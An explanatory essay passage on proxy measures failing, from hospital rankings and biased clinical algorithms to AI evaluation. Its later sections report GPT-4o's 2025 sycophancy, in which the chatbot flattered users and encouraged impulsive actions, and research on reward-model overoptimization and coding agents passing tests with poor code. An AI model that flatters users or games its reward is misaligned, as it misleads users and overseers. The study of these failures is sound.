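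There is little evidence yet on whether the tables have improved care. Every trust entered them at the same time, and in 2026 NHS England changed both the measures and the way it divides trusts into segments, so a trust can move without getting better or worse. Catia Nicodemo, a health economist, warned at the launch that trusts might concentrate on whatever affects their rank most, even if their main problem is elsewhere. The closest precedent is the star ratings that England gave its hospitals from 2001 to 2005. Carol Propper and colleagues (2008) found that long waits for planned treatment fell faster in England than in Scotland, which had no such ratings. The ratings rewarded shorter waits, so this finding shows that rankings can change what they measure, but it is little evidence about the rest of care.

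### Improvement on paper and neglect off it

Ontario's cancer agency runs a widely admired scheme that sets targets for regional networks, ranks them and can withhold money. One evaluation found lasting improvement in 89% of the cancer indicators that the agency had prioritised over 15 years. But *Incentivizing performance in health care* reports complaints of paperwork, low morale and insensitive measures from interviews that Jenna Evans, a researcher working with the agency, held with 147 administrators and clinical leaders in its cancer and kidney programmes. These complaints don't prove that patients suffered. Evans asked directly about negative consequences, and nobody counted how often the problems occurred. However, the indicators could not have revealed such problems either, however much they improved.

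Unmeasured work may sometimes make the difference between good hospitals and bad ones. Berenson and Rice discuss a study of American hospitals with high and low death rates after heart attacks. Interviews with staff found no difference in the protocols for treating heart attacks, which are easy to check, so a scorecard of protocols would have given both groups the same mark. The hospitals with low death rates had clearer shared goals, more involved managers, better communication and a habit of looking for the causes of mistakes. The study relied on staff who may have known how well their hospital was doing, so it can't prove that these differences saved lives.

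Researchers can detect neglect when it shows up in records that nobody is paid to change. Doran's team could see unrewarded care slipping because doctors still recorded it, and Medicare records let Dranove's team see the patients whom surgeons had turned away. Other kinds of neglect go unrecorded. Saver and colleagues cite a British study which concluded that the points scheme had changed consultations, so that doctors pursued their indicators and patients' own concerns went unheard. If a patient meant to mention a lump but never did, the practice's records would show a completed blood pressure check and no mention of the lump.

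## Audits and incident reports of algorithms in use

Hospitals now use many models trained on medical records to decide which patients get extra attention, and these models can't account for anything the records leave out. Researchers can audit a model by comparing its scores with a better measure of what it is supposed to predict, if they can obtain both. The two best-known audits in medicine examined a tool for finding patients with complex needs and a tool for predicting sepsis. Both tools were trained on labels that mostly recorded what the health system had done for patients, which is easier to look up than how ill they were.

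### Cost as a proxy for health need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give people with several chronic illnesses extra primary care appointments and dedicated nurses to coordinate their care. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose who gets them. Such software scores about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates.

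In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the most widely used tools. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool calculated each patient's risk score from a year of insurance claims data, which included age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race. The health system automatically selected patients in the top 3% for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

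The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explained that cost is appealing because it summarises a person's health needs efficiently, many data sets include it, and the data doesn't have to be cleaned. The last two reasons are about convenience, as in Yankelovich's first step. The choice was still defensible, because the programme was partly meant to save money and sicker people do cost more on average. The Society of Actuaries also evaluated ten leading tools by how well they predicted cost.

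The tool did well by that standard. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients cost $4,995. Black patients had slightly higher scores on average, so an auditor who compared only the averages would have seen no sign of bias against them.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients with equal scores. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Test results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. The scores were equal because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but to get care, patients also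 need transport, time off work, childcare and a doctor they trust.

A model can predict cost perfectly and still rank patients badly, as a simplified example shows. Patients with good access to care generate $2,000 of spending a year for each chronic condition, while those with poor access generate $1,200. The programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Access to care | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Offered a place |
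|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Good | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| B | 5 | Poor | $6,000 | $6,000 | No |
| C | 4 | Good | $8,000 | $8,000 | Yes |

A and B have the same needs, but only A gets a place. C also gets one, despite being healthier than B. B would need to have seven conditions to qualify. More data or a better algorithm would not help, because the predictions contain no errors.

To estimate how much this mattered at the real hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the gap in health. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured health by the number of conditions a patient had, another proxy, which counts mild high blood pressure as much as heart failure.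 This count may also understate the gap if patients with poor access to care have more undiagnosed illnesses.

Doctors could correct the scores but changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same records with the same method, changing only the label. For each model, the table shows what the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for.

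| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting its own label, but all of them are reasonably good at predicting the other labels. The choice of label affects who gets selected much more than it affects accuracy. A developer who compared the models only on overall accuracy could easily treat the choice as a technical detail.

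The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with one that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They did not need new inputs or a new statistical technique. The 84% reduction comes from a test on past data, not from a change in patients' care.

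The study did not name the tool, but newspapers identified it as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum. Within days of publication, New York State's regulators sent a letter demanding that Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, stop using the tool or show that it was not discriminatory. Obermeyer's team began working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better label for a future version. A rule adopted by the US health department in 2024 requires hospitals and insurers that take federal money to look for tools whose inputs measure traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Checking the inputs for race would not have exposed the bias in Impact Pro, because the tool did not use race and the problem was in the label.

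Health systems want to help the patients who would benefit most, and even with a better measure of need, they would still be assuming that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) tested a care-management programme in Camden, New Jersey, in a randomised trial of 800 patients who were often in hospital. Within 180 days, 62.3% of those in the programme had returned to hospital, compared with 61.7% of the others. Other programmes may work better, but the trial shows that being very ill does not guarantee that a patient will benefit from extra help.

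### Strokes that never reach the record

Cost differs from illness, but a label can also refer to the right thing and record it badly. In the stroke example from the first section, a model picked out people who had had a colonoscopy or a benign breast lump. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) argue in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data in general measure neither inputs nor outcomes perfectly.

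Because only some strokes end in a billing code, the model learns:

recorded rate = true rate × share of strokes that reach the record

If 2% of people who often see a doctor have a stroke in a given year, and 90% of those strokes are recorded, the recorded rate is 1.8%. If 3% of people who rarely see a doctor have a stroke, but only 40% of those strokes are recorded, the recorded rate is 1.2%. A model trained on these records will rank the first group as higher risk, even though the second group has the higher stroke rate.

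Testing the model on new patients from the same hospital would not reveal the mistake, because their records miss strokes in the same way. Using the model could make the mistake worse. If the hospital offers scans to the highest-scoring patients, it will find more minor strokes among them, and the next version of the model will rank them even higher. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that machine learning can magnify existing errors as well as reproduce them.

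This problem is harder to fix than the cost label. The hospital in the 2019 audit already had diagnoses and laboratory results that measured health more closely than spending did. No existing record lists undiagnosed strokes, so researchers would have to examine a random sample of people, including those who never come to the clinic, to count them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often find early sepsis hard to recognise. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and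 validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and many of those were already getting treatment. The model caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

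The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals and departments bill differently. It also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to a health system or to patients, though he did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

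The timing matters because the original model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. In an extreme case, a model's only information about sepsis might be whether a patient is on antibiotics. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis and all of them eventually receive antibiotics, as do 90 of the other 900. If researchers include scores from after the antibiotic orders, the model has an AUC of 0.95. If they use only scores from before the orders, its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The 0.95 is correct, but a doctor who has just prescribed antibiotics for suspected sepsis learns nothing from the alert.

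Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in the Epic model, again at Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 using only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, an early sign that the doctor suspects infection. Results varied between hospitals, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the model's first version, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

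Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that it learns from each hospital's own records and uses the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. It was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the study counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The second version is therefore an improvement, and it no longer depends heavily on what doctors already suspect.

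It still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A hospital that wanted to find cases beginning in the next 12 hours would have to check 21 to 35 alerts for each case it found. The threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

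The new label also counts patients whose sepsis nobody noticed as not having it, because researchers treat an infection as suspected only if a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics. The 2026 study therefore shows that the model can often flag sepsis a few hours before doctors suspect it, but not whether it finds the patients whom doctors miss. Alerts might also prompt the orders that define a case, a mild form of the self-fulfilling predictions described earlier, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched versions. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

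By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its algorithm in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### When accurate records answer the wrong question

A model can learn a misleading rule even when its labels accurately record the right outcome. In the 1990s Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, helped develop models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. His neural network had an AUC of 0.86. Another model trained on the same data learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death, probably because doctors took asthma so seriously that they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive.

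*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) uses this case to introduce "target specification bias", a mismatch between what decision-makers want to predict and what the labels capture. The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if everyone received the same care, but the hospitals' labels recorded, correctly, who died under the care that patients actually received.

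In a hypothetical example, 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, but they receive intensive care and only 5% die. Patients without asthma receive ordinary care, and 10% die. The records correctly show that patients with asthma die half as often as those without it. If a hospital relied on that difference to send patients with asthma home, their death rate could triple.

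Tal distinguishes this bias from the errors in the earlier cases. A health system can use diagnoses instead of cost as a label, and it can record strokes better. But it cannot collect data on how patients would have fared if doctors had treated everyone alike. Analysts have to infer that from existing data, using assumptions about what the treatment did.

Tal considers the objection that a machine-learning model is only supposed to fit the world as it is, and is accurate if it does. Tal replies that labels only stand in for the quantity people want to know, and that predictions can match the labels well even when the labels are a poor stand-in. This seems right, but it means that whether a model is biased depends on the decision it is used for. A manager who wants to know how many pneumonia patients will die next winter under the hospital's usual care needs exactly what the records contain.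 A model that is accurate for that purpose can still be dangerous when a doctor uses it to decide whom to send home.

Tal's proposed remedy comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can produce. Physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from this ideal and include the uncertainty in its stated accuracy. Tal wants developers of medical models to do the same, instead of reporting only how often predictions match labels. The comparison is useful for deciding what to report, but the estimate is much harder to make in medicine. Physicists can vary the density of the atoms in a clock to see what happens, while doctors cannot ethically withhold intensive care from patients with asthma to get a better label.

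### Why tools fail before or after launch

Developers sometimes know about such a mismatch and carry on. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, examined ten recent papers that described new decision tools based on free text in medical records. In three of them, the label did not fit the stated clinical goal:

- A tool to find undiagnosed depression in cancer patients learned from recorded diagnoses, so it treated patients with undiagnosed depression as patients without it.
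- A tool to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's official criteria learned from past decisions that had not always followed the criteria.
- A tool to choose the best treatment for back pain learned which treatments patients had been referred for, with no follow-up data on whether the treatments worked.

All three papers discussed these problems. The developers used the data they had because better labels would have taken too much time or money, and they found other goals that the data could support, such as automating a task or testing whether an extra source of data improved accuracy. The papers' summaries disclosed less than the full texts, and the abstract on back pain still described the model as "suggesting optimal treatments". Ten papers from a narrow search cannot show how common such mismatches are, and Kernahan and colleagues could detect only those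 that the papers disclosed.

Tools also fail for reasons unrelated to labels. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, Cleland and colleagues, 2026) draws on 16 interviews with staff at a large government hospital and the team that introduced a chatbot there. The chatbot gave staff quick access to clinical and operational information. The team tried to fix the early mismatches between the chatbot and the hospital, but new regulations, infrastructure changes and shifts in working practices created others. The hospital eventually dropped the chatbot, an outcome that a test of its answers at launch could not have predicted.

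In MDLinx's *AI tools that died once they met the reality of clinical workflow* (2026), the physician Thomas Kingsley argues that most promising tools fail because their designers did not consider clinicians' workflow, not because the tools don't work. The tools that Kernahan and colleagues describe suggest that "work" needs a more careful definition, because a depression model could match its labels closely and fit into a doctor's day but still miss the patients it was meant to find.

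### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem outside medicine with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering them and praising bad ideas. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week after the release, acknowledged that the chatbot had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

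OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score a model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

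Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model and the rest kept the old one, and the results suggested that people liked the new one. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems.

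Some expert testers who had talked with the model at length felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were mostly concerned about changes in its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and these concerns, which nobody could quantify. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

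By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when the A/B tests looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. The company said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, invite some users to try new versions early, and add tests for sycophancy.

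The decision fits Yankelovich's second step closely. OpenAI had no score for sycophancy, so sycophancy did not affect a decision based on scores. The company promised both to measure sycophancy and to let judgement overrule the measurements, two remedies that people often present as alternatives.

OpenAI wrote its account within days, called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures. It did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up signal, so the role of that signal remains a plausible guess. The expert testers' unease may also seem more predictive in hindsight than it was, because OpenAI did not report how many earlier updates, if any, had worried testers but turned out to be harmless. If such false alarms are common, letting testers block releases will delay many good updates as well as the occasional bad one.

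### Who can carry out an audit

Obermeyer and colleagues note that most large-scale algorithms are proprietary, so researchers usually have to study them from the outside. They can show that a tool treats two groups differently, but they have to guess why. In the 2019 audit, the team could trace the bias to the label because they had the tool's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was trained to predict and data on the patients' later health. Few others have had such access. Scientific American asked eight of the top health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries about the findings, and all declined to comment.

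The researchers could test the Epic model because their own hospitals used it. Even so, Wong and colleagues got Epic's internal validation figures for the second version through an online meeting with the company. Smaller hospitals often lack the staff to run such tests. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey and found that 61% of the US hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias.

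Audits are also slow. The Michigan team published its test of the first sepsis model three years after the model's release, and the four-system test of the second version took a little longer. By then, doctors had used both versions on large numbers of patients. Incident reports appear sooner, but the company involved usually writes them and decides what to include. Outsiders could see that GPT-4o had started flattering users, but they learned of the testers' unease only because OpenAI chose to mention it.

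## Experiments comparing AI test scores with results for people

Experimenters, unlike auditors, can change how strongly a system is optimized for a score, or randomly assign who uses it, and then measure the goal separately. The most tightly controlled experiments use artificial goals that researchers can measure exactly. Others compare test scores with the code that software maintainers accept, the conclusions people reach after asking a chatbot for medical advice, or the cancers that appear after screening.

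### Reward models and a known goal

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which one they will choose. Its score then guides the chatbot's training. The score is a proxy for human judgement, and checking it at every stage would mean paying people to rate a huge number of answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of collecting human judgements by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called it the "gold" model and treated its score as the true goal. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers.

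The researchers then pursued a high proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a question and the answer with the highest proxy score wins. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. Either way the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. These curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

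reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

R is the average gold score, with the original language model's score set to zero. The distance d measures how far the answers have moved from those the original model would give. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant α reflects how much the gold score gains from moving away, and β reflects how fast that gain shrinks. Both constants depend on the method and the reward model.

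For best-of-n selection, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out the whole curve. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers, and choosing among 60,000 gives a worse result than choosing among ten. In general, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

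Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is better evidence for the formula than fitting it to all the results afterwards would have been.

Gao and colleagues think the fall occurs because optimisation produces answers unlike any that the proxy model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy would give higher scores to longer and longer answers, even past the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen chatbots become long-winded in this way in other experiments. Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because normally distributed errors make the gain smaller than the score suggests but never reverse it, as with the 1,000 clinics in the theory section.

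Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller one. Penalising the language model for moving away from that point, a common precaution, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, although other settings might give a different result. Collecting fresh ratings during training looks more promising. If the constants stay the same, training in k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × ln k to the final score, so four rounds add twice as much as two.

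But the gold model is not a person, and it had the same basic design as the proxies, so it may have shared some of their errors, which the experiment would then have missed. The experiment also could not show what happens when people give high ratings to the wrong thing, as may have happened when users gave a thumbs-up to flattery from GPT-4o. Gao and colleagues warn that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, so the curves may not hold for more capable systems.

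Removing the reward model does not solve the problem. Some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, train the chatbot directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with half the error of a simpler curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. But the study measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answer to a human one, which is another proxy.

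### How often a wrong reward backfires

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in thousands of small simulated environments, such as a grid that an agent must cross without falling off a cliff. In each environment they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two to make a series of proxies, each less like the true reward than the last. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimized the proxy more strongly.

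That percentage depends on the worlds and rewards sampled, so it is not an estimate for real AI systems. But it does show that a wrong reward often does no damage of this kind, even when an agent pursues it very hard.

Their explanation is geometric. Each way of behaving is a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and these points form a shape with flat sides and corners. A reward corresponds to a direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly similar directions, increasing one at first increases the other. Once the agent reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn, and the new path may reduce the true reward.

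In a hypothetical example, a cleaning robot starts out idle and has five hours to fill. An hour of cleaning is worth 1 and an hour of straightening cushions is worth nothing, but the proxy gives 2 points for an hour of cleaning and 3 for an hour of straightening cushions.

| | Cleaning | Cushions | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 hours | 0 hours | 0 | 0 |
| No idle time left | 2 hours | 3 hours | 13 | 2 |
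| End of training | 0 hours | 5 hours | 15 | 0 |

If training follows the steepest increase in the proxy, the robot first replaces idle time with both kinds of work. Once work fills all five hours, the robot can gain the last two proxy points only by giving up cleaning. This is the same multitask problem as with the doctor's blood pressure bonus, but it results from a training procedure rather than a worker's desire for money.

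Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall. They prove that the rule works, but it requires the designer to supply an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the limit is too low, the true reward can still fall, and if it is too high, training stops too early.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers write automatic tests to check whether code does what it should, and passing these tests is an easily measured proxy for good work. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified is a standard set of 500 tasks based on real problems from open-source projects. An AI system's solution counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the human solution. The maintainers who decide what goes into a project also care whether other people can read the code, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether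 it will cause problems later.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared test scores with staff reviews on 18 tasks from two large projects. Its *Research Update* (2025) reports that an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions in detail and judged that none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not perform its main function correctly.

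METR estimated that a person could fix each of those four in 26 minutes on average, while people had taken about 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks themselves. The agent's work might therefore still have saved time, but the estimate is rough and excludes the time needed to find the faults.

In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. To avoid attributing to the AI models rejections that partly reflect how much maintainers differ, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% would count as 50%.

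Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of these were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. The automatic score also seemed to be improving 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the acceptance rate, but this result is weak because most of the difference disappeared when METR counted only the models that were the best of their time.

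METR notes that the agents had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and that better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual checking tools. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. The measured gap may therefore be out of date, but tests still check only what their writers thought to include.

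Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require details that aren't in the instructions, so correct solutions fail, while others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI had recommended this harder benchmark after finding flaws in SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew its recommendation after the audit.

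The best score on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least about 75 of the broken ones. It may have guessed the unstated details, or the tests may have been too easy. Either way, a reader cannot tell whether the score overstates or understates the share of problems the model solved.

### Medical chatbots and the people who use them

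A language model can pass a medical test and still not help a patient, because the patient has to describe the problem and decide what to do with the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this at the University of Oxford in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten short stories about someone with symptoms and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant read up to two stories, then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups had to consult a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an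 internet search or their own knowledge.

When given the full story, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group than among people who used the models, so a little under half of the control group's answers included a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

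The conversations show where the knowledge went missing.

| Stage | A relevant condition appears |
|---|---|
| Model receives the full story | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| Model talks with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Fewer than 34.5% |

The first loss occurred because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of these the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. The second loss occurred because people could not tell which of the models' suggestions were correct. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose only slightly better than at random.

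The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but a model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The usual tests did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues collected 236 multiple-choice questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the answer right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models simulating patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones. A developer who used them as a cheaper proxy for human testing would have overestimated average performance and learned little about which stories people found difficult.

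The participants were not ill, so they may have taken less care than people with real symptoms, who can also notice things that a written story leaves out. All three models date from 2024. A newer model might ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss, but licensing exam scores would not show whether it did. The study recorded what people said they would do, but did not measure whether anyone got better treatment or recovered sooner, and for a minor complaint a wrong answer may have no consequences.

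### Polyps, tumours and the cancers that screening misses

AI for medical imaging has been tested in much larger trials with real patients, but it matters what those trials measure. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel and removes them. Adenomas are the kind that can turn into cancer, usually over ten years or more. The standard proxy for a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

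Good evidence supports this proxy. Douglas Corley and colleagues (2014) studied 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 American doctors and found that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk that the patient would later develop bowel cancer. Michal Kaminski and colleagues (2017) found that when Polish doctors improved their rate, their later patients had fewer cancers, which is stronger evidence that raising the rate helps.

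AI systems that mark possible polyps on the screen also raise the adenoma detection rate. Cesare Hassan and colleagues (2023) combined 21 randomised trials with 18,232 patients and found detection rates of 44.0% with AI and 35.9% without. If Corley's relation held for these extra adenomas, the eight-point rise would prevent about a fifth of later cancers. But the extra adenomas were mostly small, and the review found no clear increase in the advanced ones that are most likely to become cancer. Doctors using AI also removed more harmless polyps. Doctors with high detection rates may also be better at finding flat or hidden lesions, cleaning the bowel and removing polyps completely, and software that marks small polyps does not provide this additional care.

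None of these trials measured cancer, because doing so would require a very large trial. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 630 cancers, by the formula in the section on drug trials. Corley's team counted 712 in its study, so at that rate a trial would need roughly 280,000 colonoscopies and years of follow-up. An international panel writing in the *BMJ* in 2025 instead used a simulation, which predicted about 11 fewer cancers and 2 fewer deaths per 10,000 people over ten years. The panel weakly advised against routine use, because more people would need repeat colonoscopies for a small and uncertain benefit. The American Gastroenterological Association considered similar evidence that year and made no recommendation.

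The trials also did not record how doctors perform when the software is off. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that the detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after four Polish centres introduced it. Doctors may have come to rely on the software, but the comparison was not randomised, and the patients or workload may also have changed.

A Swedish trial of breast screening measured results closer to what matters for patients. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. In early results, screening with AI found 338 cancers and ordinary screening found 262. The number of false alarms was similar, and radiologists had 44% less reading work with AI.

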